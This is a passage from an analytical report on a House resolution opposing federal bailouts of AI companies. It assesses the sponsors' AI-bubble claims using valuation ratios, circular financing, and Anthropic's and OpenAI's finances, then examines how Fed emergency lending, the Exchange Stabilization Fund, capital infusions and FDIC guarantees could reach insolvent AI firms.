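That dependence was visible on November 23, 2026, when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he had resigned. Its shares rose 31 percent, adding about $1 trillion to its value (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*), and the Nasdaq index gained 7 percent (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Nvidia surges 30% after Jensen Huang reinstated as CEO*). The index could presumably fall as much on one company's bad results as it rose on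 this personnel decision.

The sponsors say the market's price-to-earnings ratio is almost as high as at the peak of the 1990s technology bubble. Of the several such ratios, the cyclically adjusted ratio associated with the economist Robert Shiller best fits their claim. It divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. It peaked at about 44 in December 1999 and had reached about 40 by late 2025.

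This ratio looks high when profits have grown quickly. Suppose a company's yearly earnings rose steadily from $4 to $10 a share over ten years, for an average of $7, and a share now costs $250. The share costs 25 times current earnings but almost 36 times the ten-year average. The adjusted ratio is useful because current profits may not last, but it is less useful if they do.

Other ratios are less alarming. In August 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, traded at about 34 times the past year's earnings and 25 times expected earnings, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2000 the index traded at roughly 60 times expected earnings. But expected earnings are forecasts, and they may be too high if AI companies are inflating one another's sales.

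### Market value as a share of GDP

The sponsors write that one AI firm is worth roughly 16 percent of GDP, while the leading technology firm of the 1990s peaked at less than 6 percent. The AI firm is evidently Nvidia, whose market value first passed $5 trillion in October 2025, about 16 percent of the roughly $31 trillion GDP at the time.

The sponsors' figures imply that GDP had risen to about $33 trillion by the time of the resolution, since they say that ten or fewer AI firms worth more than $27 trillion come to more than 80 percent of it. Nvidia would have to be worth about $5.3 trillion to reach 16 percent of GDP. *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the company was worth almost $4 trillion after Huang's return, or about 12 percent of GDP. One trading day earlier, it had been worth about $3 trillion, or 9 percent.

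The 1990s figure is slightly off too. Cisco, which made networking equipment, peaked at a market value of about $555 billion in March 2000, or 5.5 percent of GDP. But Microsoft had reached about $620 billion at the end of 1999, or 6.4 percent of that year's GDP.

These errors are small. The larger problem is that market value is an amount at one moment, while GDP is the value of what the country produces in a year. Dividing the first by the second gives a length of time. At 16 percent of GDP, Nvidia is worth about 58 days of American production. That shows how large the company is, but shareholders are buying its future profits, which GDP doesn't measure. Nvidia also sells chips worldwide, while GDP counts only what the United States produces.

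Two companies worth $5.4 trillion each would have the same ratio of market value to GDP, whatever they earned. If one earned $270 billion a year and the other $27 billion, their shares would cost 20 and 200 times earnings respectively, and the second would be far more likely to be overpriced. Cisco was smaller than Nvidia relative to GDP but much more expensive relative to its profits, since its shares sold for well over 100 times yearly earnings at the peak.

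The $27 trillion figure has the same limitation. The sponsors do not name the ten or fewer firms, but Apple alone is worth about $5 trillion, and most of its revenue comes from phones and other devices that it sold long before ChatGPT. The sponsors also describe the firms as "posting record profits", which does not suggest a bubble. At 34 times earnings, $27 trillion corresponds to about $800 billion of profit a year. Whether the price makes sense depends on whether the firms can earn that much and keep earning it.

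### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, which then spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make.

The chipmaker now reports $10 billion in sales and, ignoring other costs, $7 billion in profit. It has $3 billion less cash than it started with, and it owns shares in the developer. If investors value the chipmaker at 25 times earnings and expect the same sale every year, the $7 billion profit adds $175 billion to its market value, even though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet.

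If the developer then uses the chips to sell $12 billion a year of AI services to the public, the investment was good and the developer can pay for its next order itself. If it sells only $2 billion, it cannot place another order without more of the chipmaker's money. The chipmaker then loses the sales, the $175 billion and most of the value of its shares in the developer. Telecom equipment makers lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and suffered badly when those customers failed.

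Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic has this structure. According to the investment site inter.capital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Even the full $33 billion would cover less than a third of that spending. Anthropic must get the rest from customers or other investors, so a much smaller share of the spending is Amazon's own money than in the example.

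OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was more circular in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year. The figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors had to cover the difference.

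The sponsors accuse federal regulators of avoiding "robust scrutiny" of these deals. They give no example of a regulator declining to act, and the deals are generally legal if companies disclose them properly. But the sponsors are right that an investor who sees only the chipmaker's sales cannot tell how much of the money came from outside.

### Two readings of Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of the bubble claim than most of the numbers in the preamble, because it shows what one leading AI company earns, spends and has promised to spend. Dayen in The American Prospect and Bolt on Townhall both cited the revenue of $16.3 billion and net loss of $80.7 billion that it reported for the first half of 2026. Dayen concluded that the industry was spending far more than it could earn, while Bolt thought the loss was much less alarming than it looked.

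Bolt is right about the loss. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that $72.4 billion of it, or 90 percent, was a charge for the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may take shares currently worth $1 billion instead of repayment. If the share price triples, the note is worth $3 billion. The company owes the investor that value, so it records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash.

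Anthropic thus reported a huge loss because investors thought it was doing well. If its share price had fallen, the same rule would have produced an accounting profit. Dayen wrote that Anthropic attributed much of the loss to "an accounting change". The value of the notes had changed, not the company's accounting methods. The charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company, but it doesn't bring the company closer to bankruptcy.

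The operating loss, which leaves out the notes, was $693 million. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and Tully calculates that $3.45 billion was left after spending on equipment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic has therefore used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, so it does not look much like a typical failed dot-com.

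Bolt also says the loss looks "far less dramatic" if Anthropic's reported $2 trillion valuation holds up. This reassurance is weaker, because the dispute over a bubble is about whether such valuations will hold up.

Dayen has better support for his claim that the important numbers are the future commitments, which he puts at $518 billion to $807 billion. The lower figure appeared in September with an early version of the prospectus, and Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic could not cancel most of the spending. The October filing left the total blank, so reporters calculated it themselves. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, 70 percent of it non-cancellable.

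An amended filing on November 2 put Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). Together they come to more than $1 trillion. These figures help the sponsors' case, though the sponsors could not have known them on October 29.

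Dayen goes too far, however, when he calls this money that Anthropic "owes" to its "creditors". Anthropic has promised to buy computing power later, whereas a debtor must pay back money it has already received. If Anthropic buys $10 billion of computing power and sells it to customers as $15 billion of AI services, the commitment has made it richer.

The difference between purchase commitments and debt shrinks if demand collapses. A company that must buy $100 billion of computing it no longer needs, and can resell it for only $40 billion, loses $60 billion, just as if it owed a debt of that size. Leases, which make up part of Anthropic's total, are closer to debt than ordinary purchases are, and companies record them as liabilities once they start using the asset. Some contracts are much easier to leave. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is worth up to $45 billion, but either side can end it with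 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital.

Dayen also writes that Anthropic owes between $113 and $200 for every dollar it made in 2025. These two figures are inconsistent, because if $518 billion is 113 times the company's 2025 revenue, then $807 billion is about 176 times, not 200. The choice of year matters even more, because Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast. Even the newer total of $895.4 billion is only 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

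The commitments also extend over about two decades, according to Rijo. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current revenue. The actual payments will vary from year to year, and the company also has to pay staff and other costs. It can probably afford the commitments if its revenue keeps growing, but it would be in serious trouble if its revenue fell by half.

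### The third quarter of 2026

The newest results cover July through September. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from its amended filing. OpenAI is still private, so its results come from leaks and from documents it gave investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the valuation each company was seeking in November.

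| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Valuation sought | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The adjusted results exclude stock-based pay. At OpenAI, this pay came to $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in three months.

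OpenAI's margin improved from −150 percent in the second quarter. But revenue rose by $3.3 billion while adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with about $1.24 of extra costs. Some of those costs are for training future models, and OpenAI could cut them in an emergency, at the risk of falling behind its rivals. The company had recently completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round, about the size of one quarter's adjusted loss. It depends on investors' continued confidence, which makes it a much better example for the sponsors than Anthropic.

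Anthropic is healthier, but its valuation also depends on a great deal of growth. At the Nasdaq 100's multiples of 25 to 34 times earnings, a company worth $1.4 trillion would earn $41 billion to $56 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was running at about $10 billion a year before stock pay, interest and taxes. Its unadjusted result for the quarter was a $567 million loss, mostly because of $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

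Anthropic's offering still raised $81.3 billion, more than any other in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On November 19, their first day of trading, the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price, even though American stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That gain is weak evidence for or against a bubble, since many dot-com companies rose far more on their first day and were bankrupt within three years.

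The best evidence against a bubble is revenue growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and OpenAI's was nearly three times. Their customers, unlike those of many dot-com companies, are paying for services they use today. But a company can be overvalued even when demand for its services is strong. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25 times its annualized revenue, while spending more than $2 for each dollar it takes in.

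### Factories, electricity bills and the White House adviser

Three of the preamble's claims have little to do with whether AI shares are overpriced. The first is that investment in factory construction in mid-2026 was down more than 25 percent from its 2024 peak. The sponsors put this next to a complaint that AI draws resources away from other industries. Data centers and factories do compete for electricians and electrical equipment. But the 2024 peak came during a rush to build chip and battery plants subsidized under two 2022 laws, and some decline was likely once companies finished them.

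The sponsors also say that data centers are raising household electricity bills, which is well supported in some regions. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American grid operator, has attributed billions of dollars in higher costs to data centers, because PJM must pay more to keep enough power plants available. Elsewhere, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Higher bills are a harm from the AI boom itself, whether or not it ends in a crash.

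Finally, the sponsors write that the White House adviser on AI was personally invested in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while he pushed to remove obstacles for the industry. They mean David Sacks. The number comes from a November 2025 New York Times analysis of his financial disclosures, which counted 708 technology investments in all. Many of the 449 were software companies that advertise AI features, so the number overstates how closely his wealth was tied to companies like OpenAI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and he had ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some holdings. The claim gives a reason to distrust officials who promise not to bail out AI companies, but it isn't evidence that those companies are overvalued.

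### Whether a crash would spread

The sponsors' most important claim is that the collapse of an AI bubble could do as much damage as the 2008 crisis. Official assessments have been divided. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and described AI-focused technology companies' share prices as stretched. That month Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said that an AI bust was possible but unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because companies had not paid for the boom mainly with debt.

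He argues that the harm depends on who loses money. If a company has sold $80 billion of shares and fails, its shareholders lose up to $80 billion and may spend less, which hurts the economy. If it has borrowed $80 billion from banks and insurers, they may fail too, or stop lending to everyone else. Losses fell mostly on shareholders in the dot-com crash and on lenders in the housing crash.

That reassurance weakened within months. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements said AI companies were moving from funding investment with their own profits to funding it with debt. Anthropic instead raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, which is money it does not have to repay. But its suppliers may borrow to build the data centers it has promised to use, and their lenders would depend on Anthropic paying its bills. If Anthropic stopped paying, it could cause losses for lenders it had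 never dealt with, even though it has little debt of its own. The size of those losses would depend on how much the suppliers had borrowed and how easily they could find other customers.

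## The federal rescue powers it opposes

If lenders to AI companies began to fail, officials at the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the FDIC would have to decide whether to rescue them. In clause 1 of Casar's draft, the House opposes four methods of rescue: emergency loans under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, direct capital infusions and a debt guarantee program. The words "or otherwise" follow the list to cover any other method.

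The four tools differ most in whether Congress must approve them. Large capital infusions and bank debt guarantees need a new vote, so the House could block either by not approving it. The Fed and the Treasury can use the other two without a vote.

| Tool | Who decides | Who can get help | New vote of Congress? | Last used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) loans | At least five Fed governors, with the Treasury secretary's approval | Firms that pass the Fed's solvency test, through a program open to five or more | No | 2023–24, for banks |
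| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Treasury secretary, with the president's approval | Almost anyone, but it may not guarantee money-market funds | No | 2025, for Argentina |
| Large capital infusions | Treasury, once Congress creates a program | Whoever the new law covers | Yes | 2008–09, for banks, AIG and carmakers |
| Bank debt guarantees | FDIC and Fed boards by two-thirds votes, with the Treasury secretary's consent | Solvent banks, their holding companies and affiliates | Yes | 2008–09, for banks |

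### Emergency loans from the Fed

Section 13(3) dates from 1932. According to *Federal Reserve*, a Congressional Research Service report on emergency lending, the Fed used it to make 123 loans to ordinary businesses by 1936, totaling $1.5 million, and then lent nothing to nonbanks under it until 2008. In 2008 the law still let the Fed lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" that had acceptable collateral and could not borrow elsewhere. The Fed used this power to arrange special help for four firms it considered too big to fail: Bear Stearns, AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America. It was supposed only to lend, but it got around that limit by setting up companies and lending them money to buy troubled assets from Bear Stearns and AIG.

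Congress rewrote the section in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed can now lend under it only through a program with "broad-based eligibility", which excludes any program set up to help "a single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy. The program's purpose must be to provide liquidity to the financial system, "and not to aid a failing financial company." The Fed must send Congress the borrowers' names and the loan terms within seven days.

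The 2010 law defined an insolvent borrower as one already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. David Vitter, then a Republican senator from Louisiana, was among those who asked for a broader definition, and the Federal Reserve (2015) told him in a letter that its final rule would have one. Under that rule, *Availability and terms of credit* (2022) in the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm is also insolvent if it has generally not paid its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days, or if the Fed decides for any other reason that it is insolvent. At least five firms must be eligible for each program.

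The clause therefore largely repeats existing law when it opposes section 13(3) loans to insolvent AI companies. The law is stricter in one respect, because it also bars the Fed from setting up a program for a single AI developer, even a solvent one. The clause does not mention solvent developers.

The clause is stricter in another respect. A company can owe more than its assets are worth and still pay its bills on time for a year or two, especially if investors keep funding it. Such a company is insolvent by the balance-sheet test but would pass both of the rule's automatic tests, so the Fed would have to judge its solvency itself. The rule lets the Fed rely on a certificate from the chief executive, but the certificate covers only bankruptcy and missed payments. An executive could therefore sign it truthfully even if the company's debts far exceeded its assets. Knowingly lying on it exposes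 the company to immediate repayment and a referral to law enforcement.

The rule also requires a "penalty" interest rate, meaning one higher than the market rate in normal times. In a panic, this can still be far below the rate that private lenders want. If data-center lenders normally pay 6 percent and investors suddenly demand 14, a Fed loan at 8 percent satisfies the rule. On $10 billion borrowed for a year, the borrower saves $600 million compared with borrowing at 14 percent.

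The Fed last used section 13(3) in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It lent to banks for up to a year against US government securities, and the Treasury pledged $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. The program made its last loan in March 2024, and a year later the Federal Reserve (2025) reported to Congress that borrowers owed nothing. The Fed counted the securities at face value, although rising interest rates had pushed their market prices lower. The Fed credits these terms with giving banks more certainty about their funding. The loans were also fairly safe, because the government pays the full face value when a bond matures. Nobody guarantees what an AI chip will be worth in five years, so the Fed would have trouble lending as generously against chips while protecting taxpayers from losses, as the law requires.

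### The lending programs of 2020

The 2010 law stopped the Fed from rescuing an individual firm, but the Fed can still rescue the market in which that firm borrows. In March 2020, as the pandemic froze credit markets, the Fed opened six programs under section 13(3). Four were revivals or close copies of programs from 2008. In the two new ones, the Fed offered to buy corporate bonds from investors and directly from the companies issuing them. A company in almost any industry could qualify if it had an investment-grade credit rating and substantial operations in the United States. The Fed later added lending to states and cities, and to businesses with fewer than 10,000 employees.

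If reopened in an AI crash, the same programs would reach much of the industry. A large cloud company with a good credit rating could sell its bonds to the Fed. Securities dealers could pledge AI companies' bonds as collateral for loans. The 2020 program for asset-backed securities accepted highly rated securities backed by equipment loans, so lenders might be able to package AI chip loans into securities that qualify. A developer with heavy losses and no investment-grade rating could not sell its bonds to the Fed, but its landlords and lenders might get help, making it easier for them to give the developer more time to pay.

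A company can also benefit from the Fed without borrowing from it. In 2020 the Fed promised to buy bonds directly from companies. The promise helped bring private buyers back, so the Fed never bought any bonds this way. Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors that April and said it did not plan to seek federal aid. It is hard to say whether the Fed had given Boeing "special assistance", the phrase in clause 1, because no public money went to the company.

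All of this was lawful under the 2010 rules. The House, under Republican control, passed bills to tighten those rules in two successive Congresses, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said that such limits would "essentially repeal" its remaining ability to act in a crisis. Her successor, Jerome Powell, also objected. Limits that applied only to AI companies would raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because the Fed would have to sort borrowers by industry during a panic, and many large banks and technology companies combine AI with other business.

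### The Exchange Stabilization Fund

The resolution goes furthest beyond existing law on the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Congress created the fund in 1934 to steady the dollar, but deleted that purpose from the statute in 1976. The Treasury secretary, with the president's approval, may now use it to "deal in gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities." The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026) calls this authority almost unlimited. Brookings' *What is the Exchange Stabilization Fund?* (2020) points out that a Treasury secretary can generally spend only what Congress has appropriated, which makes the fund an exception.

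After the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money-market funds in 2008, Congress prohibited it from doing so again. Congress lifted the ban temporarily in 2020, though the Treasury issued no guarantee. The law has no comparable ban on helping an insolvent company. A Treasury secretary would still want a legal argument for lending to an AI developer, because the statute refers to orderly exchange rates and to American obligations at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2008 the Treasury argued that guaranteeing money-market funds protected the value of the dollar. If that argument was sufficient, a similar one about a crash in AI shares might be too.

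The fund's size limits what it could do in a rescue more than its legal powers do. It had about $28 billion in liquid assets in February 2026, mostly Treasury securities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Covering OpenAI's losses alone, at their third-quarter rate, would use that up in less than eight months. The fund also held about $175 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF issues to governments. The Treasury could temporarily exchange some of these for dollars at the Fed.

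The fund can support far more lending by insuring the Fed against losses than by making loans itself. If the Treasury promises to absorb the first $20 billion of losses on $200 billion of emergency loans, the Fed loses money only if losses exceed a tenth of the total. The Treasury did this repeatedly in 2020, at first with $10 billion for each of five programs. Congress then put $500 billion into the fund and allowed some direct lending to companies, including $21.1 billion to airlines and $0.7 billion to businesses critical to national security. Of the 35 borrowers, 12 had defaulted by February 2026. AI companies would surely claim to be critical to national security too, but the authority to make those loans expired at the end of 2020.

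In the fund's most recent major use, the Treasury agreed in October 2025 to buy up to $20 billion worth of Argentine pesos. Argentina drew $2.5 billion and repaid it in December, and the arrangement remained active in February 2026. Some members of Congress complained that the administration was trying to influence an Argentine election, but they had no vote on the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could cap the fund, restrict its uses or require congressional approval for each intervention. Any of these would do more than a House resolution to stop the Treasury from using the fund to bail out AI companies.

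### Capital infusions and bank debt guarantees

A loan does little for a firm that has already lost more than it can repay. The Congressional Research Service draws this lesson from 2008, when the Fed could deal with shortages of cash but Congress had to create TARP to deal with insolvency. The authority to make new TARP commitments expired in October 2010. The Treasury has bought bank stock since then, investing more than $8 billion in community lenders under a December 2020 law, but the aim was to increase lending in poorer areas.

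Officials would therefore have to ask Congress for a new program to put tens of billions of dollars into an insolvent AI company. The House could block that program by declining to pass the bill, with or without the resolution. But officials could still use a narrower program to rescue an AI company, even if the members who voted for it had not intended that. Congress wrote TARP for "financial institutions", and the Treasury used it to rescue General Motors and Chrysler.

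The rules for debt guarantees changed more. In 2008 the FDIC guaranteed new bank debt under the systemic risk exception, which lets it set aside its duty to deal with each failed bank at the lowest cost to its insurance fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains that Congress clearly meant the exception for failed banks, but officials used it to justify a program for healthy ones. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act limited the exception to banks the FDIC has already taken over.

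Congress replaced it with a slower procedure, set out in the United States Code's *Federal Reserve System Provisions* (2023). Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must find that a "liquidity event" exists, meaning a broad and unusual breakdown in borrowing or in the sale of financial assets. The Treasury secretary must consent in writing and, in consultation with the president, set a maximum amount for the guarantees. The president then asks Congress for approval, and both chambers must pass a joint resolution before the FDIC can issue any guarantees. The Senate must consider the resolution quickly, with at most ten hours of debate. In March 2020 Congress gave its approval in advance, for that year only, but the FDIC never set up a program.

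Only solvent banks, their holding companies and affiliates qualify for the guarantees, which cannot include equity. A firm counts as solvent here if its assets exceed its debts. Neither an independent AI developer nor an insolvent bank could get a guarantee, so clause 1 adds almost nothing to the law on these guarantees. Still, the House could refuse this tool more easily than the others, by defeating the joint resolution. That would deny help to solvent banks, and the sponsors may not have meant to oppose such help.

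### How far "insolvent" reaches

Under clause 1(B), the House would oppose special assistance to rescue "insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms or financial firms with exposure" to the AI sector. It is unclear whether "insolvent" describes both kinds of firm or only the first. The draft had the same wording as the version that Casar and Waters introduced, which Manríquez quotes.

The word "insolvent" in clause 1 can reasonably be read as describing only the AI firms. The sponsors wrote "insolvent financial firms" in clause 2, so they could have repeated the word in clause 1 if they had wanted to. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026) also summarizes the resolution broadly, as opposing a bailout of corporations "impacted by the collapse of an A.I. bubble", with no mention of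 insolvency. In the same release, Waters said that big tech and Wall Street "should not expect taxpayers to rescue them".

The narrower reading fits the rest of the text better. The clause refers to preventing firms' "orderly resolutions", and regulators do not put healthy banks through orderly resolution. Clause 2 covers what should happen to insolvent financial firms, but not solvent ones that need help. Luckey also took the measure to be about financial institutions facing insolvency. The wider reading would also be extreme. Nearly every large bank and insurer has some exposure to AI, so the House would be opposing emergency loans to sound banks because a small part of their lending had gone to data centers.

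If the narrower reading is right, the clause does not oppose helping a financial firm that is solvent but illiquid. The sponsors evidently knew the difference, since they mentioned illiquidity in the preamble but not in clause 1. But they did not say which test of insolvency they meant, and a firm with plenty of assets that misses a debt payment is insolvent by the cash-flow test. The long title adds to the uncertainty by referring to companies "facing insolvency or financial collapse", which could include an illiquid one.

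When the Fed singled out four firms for help in 2008, it considered none of them insolvent. The Congressional Research Service agrees that there was no clear evidence of insolvency in any of the four cases, since asset values were falling fast and nobody knew whether they would recover. An official who sincerely held the Fed's view could have approved all four rescues without contradicting clause 1(B). This is a serious weakness in a resolution that its sponsors wrote to prevent another 2008. The 2010 law handles this better by banning rescues designed for a single company, whatever officials believe about its finances.

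The resolution doesn't define "artificial intelligence-related" either. An electric utility that went bankrupt after building power plants for data centers might count, in which case the House would be opposing a federal loan to keep it running.

### The words "for the purpose of"

Clause 1(B) applies to assistance given "for the purpose of" keeping a firm's business going or preventing its orderly resolution. Officials usually say instead that a rescue is meant to protect depositors, payments or the credit markets, and often they mean it. If the Fed opened a program to steady the corporate debt market and an insolvent AI lender survived as a result, the Fed could truthfully say that saving the lender was not its purpose.

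The Fed's own rule has the same weakness. It excludes programs "designed for the purpose of" helping specific companies avoid bankruptcy, but allows a program for a whole market even if everyone knows which company needs it most. The rule also requires five eligible firms, which helps only a little because four other firms in the same market will usually want low-cost credit too.

The sponsors could have opposed any program that keeps an insolvent AI firm in business, whatever its purpose. That standard would be harder to evade, but it would also cover much ordinary policy. When the Fed cuts interest rates in a recession, for example, it keeps some insolvent firms from failing. A purpose test is probably preferable, and it would work better if officials had to publish the names of the likely beneficiaries before lending.

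Parts 1(B) and 1(C) also differ in the purpose of the aid they cover. In 1(C), the House opposes spending money to keep an AI firm out of bankruptcy or orderly resolution. In 1(B), it also opposes helping such a firm stay in business. A federal loan to an AI company already in Chapter 11, like the one that kept General Motors running in 2009, would therefore fall outside 1(C) but probably within 1(B).

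### Three hypothetical firms

Existing law already blocks most ways of rescuing an insolvent AI developer, the case the sponsors care about most. Suppose a developer owes $60 billion, has assets worth $35 billion and stopped paying most of its bills four months ago. The Fed cannot lend to it because it fails the 90-day test, and the FDIC cannot guarantee its debts because it is not part of a banking group. The Treasury secretary could try the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's approval, but closing the $25 billion gap would take most of the fund's liquid assets. Any larger rescue would need a new law. The House would oppose all of these rescues under clause 1.

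Suppose a nonbank lender holds $12 billion of loans to data centers and owes $10 billion. It has never missed a payment, but $3 billion of its debt comes due next month and nobody will refinance it. Five Fed governors and the Treasury secretary could approve a program to buy short-term debt from such lenders, perhaps with the Exchange Stabilization Fund covering some of the losses. The 2020 programs required high credit ratings, so the Fed might have to relax its terms. The House would object under the wider reading of "insolvent" if the aim was to keep the lender in business, but not under the narrower reading.

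If the loans lost more than a sixth of their value, the lender's debts would exceed its assets. The House would then oppose the help on either reading, assuming the sponsors accept the balance-sheet test. The Fed could still lend if it believed the drop in value was temporary, since the lender has paid its bills on time. The House and the Fed would disagree about what the loans were worth, and neither could prove its valuation because private loans rarely trade.

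The third firm is a bank with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of deposits and other debts. If it loses $5 billion on AI loans, it is still solvent, with assets exceeding debts by $3 billion. It can borrow from its regional Federal Reserve Bank through the discount window, the Fed's ordinary lending to banks. The bank pays a higher rate if the Reserve Bank doubts its soundness. If regulators class it as undercapitalized, it can generally borrow for no more than 60 days in any 120-day period. This borrowing doesn't require a vote of the governors, and the House would probably not regard it as "special assistance". A section 13(3) program or an FDIC guarantee would need the usual approvals, and again the House would object only on the wider reading.

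If the bank loses $10 billion instead, it is insolvent and the FDIC takes it over. In 2008 officials kept Citigroup open by guaranteeing some of its assets, partly under the systemic risk exception. Since 2010 the FDIC can use that exception only for a bank it has already taken over. The exception would let it protect deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit and charge other banks for any loss. Using it requires two-thirds votes of the FDIC and Fed boards and a decision by the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. The House would not oppose protecting these deposits, since the bank would close. An AI company with $500 million in the bank would then get all its money back, a valuable form of federal help that clause 1 does not cover.

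### Guarantees, advance purchases and equity stakes

The four named tools are far from a complete list. In the Open Markets Institute report, Scherer uses legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as stock purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. The government can carry out overt bailouts in several ways without the Fed, the FDIC or the Exchange Stabilization Fund.

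One is a loan guarantee from another department. In 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar-panel maker. When Solyndra ran short of cash in early 2011, the department eased the terms and let new private investors recover some of their money before the government. Solyndra went bankrupt that September. The guarantee was industrial policy, but easing the terms looked much more like a bailout. A guarantee for an AI data center could follow the same course, because the department would stand to lose money if the borrower failed.

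The government can also commit in advance to buying a company's products. Suppose it agrees to pay a struggling cloud company $2 billion a year for ten years for computing that would cost $1.2 billion a year elsewhere. The company can borrow against the contract and receives an $8 billion subsidy over the decade, though officials can describe the full $20 billion as a purchase. If the price is fair and agencies need the computing, the deal is an ordinary contract. An outsider would need to know the market price to tell whether it contains a subsidy.

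Equity stakes have become more common. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded into shares. Congress had approved the grants but did not vote on the stake. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the year before, but it was not insolvent. In July 2025 the Defense Department combined several methods in one deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. It bought $400 million of preferred stock, promised a minimum price for the company's output and agreed to ensure buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory.

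"Or otherwise" covers these methods. Clause 1(B) refers to "any Federal agency", which includes the Energy, Commerce and Defense Departments, and a stock purchase would already be a direct capital infusion. But the phrase broadens only the list of methods, and the clause still applies only to insolvent firms. It would not cover an Intel-style stake in a solvent AI company, OpenAI's offer of shares, or the loan guarantee that Friar suggested in 2025, when OpenAI was able to pay its debts. The clause therefore has little effect on the support AI companies are most likely to seek before a crash, which could leave the government with more to lose when one comes.

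Covert help is harder to classify as a rescue. Raskin and her co-author Kristina Karlsson argue in *Comments from the Editors* (2026) that an AI bailout is already starting, with a bill that would weaken the environmental laws requiring public input on new data centers. Faster permits may be a bad idea, but they are not a rescue in the sense of clause 1, because a builder does not have to be failing to get them.

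Lenient bank supervision is a more plausible way to hide a bailout. In the 1980s regulators often let troubled banks stay open, and in many cases the eventual losses grew, according to the Congressional Research Service. In an AI crash, regulators could let banks delay writing down bad data-center loans, which would cost the government nothing at first. The sponsors oppose "exceptional regulatory support" in the long title, but clause 1 does not include that phrase. Clause 1(A) covers "any measure" to rescue an insolvent AI firm but does not mention banks. The House's objection would apply to leniency toward a bank only if that leniency counts as "special assistance".

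## What it would have happen to failed firms and their executives

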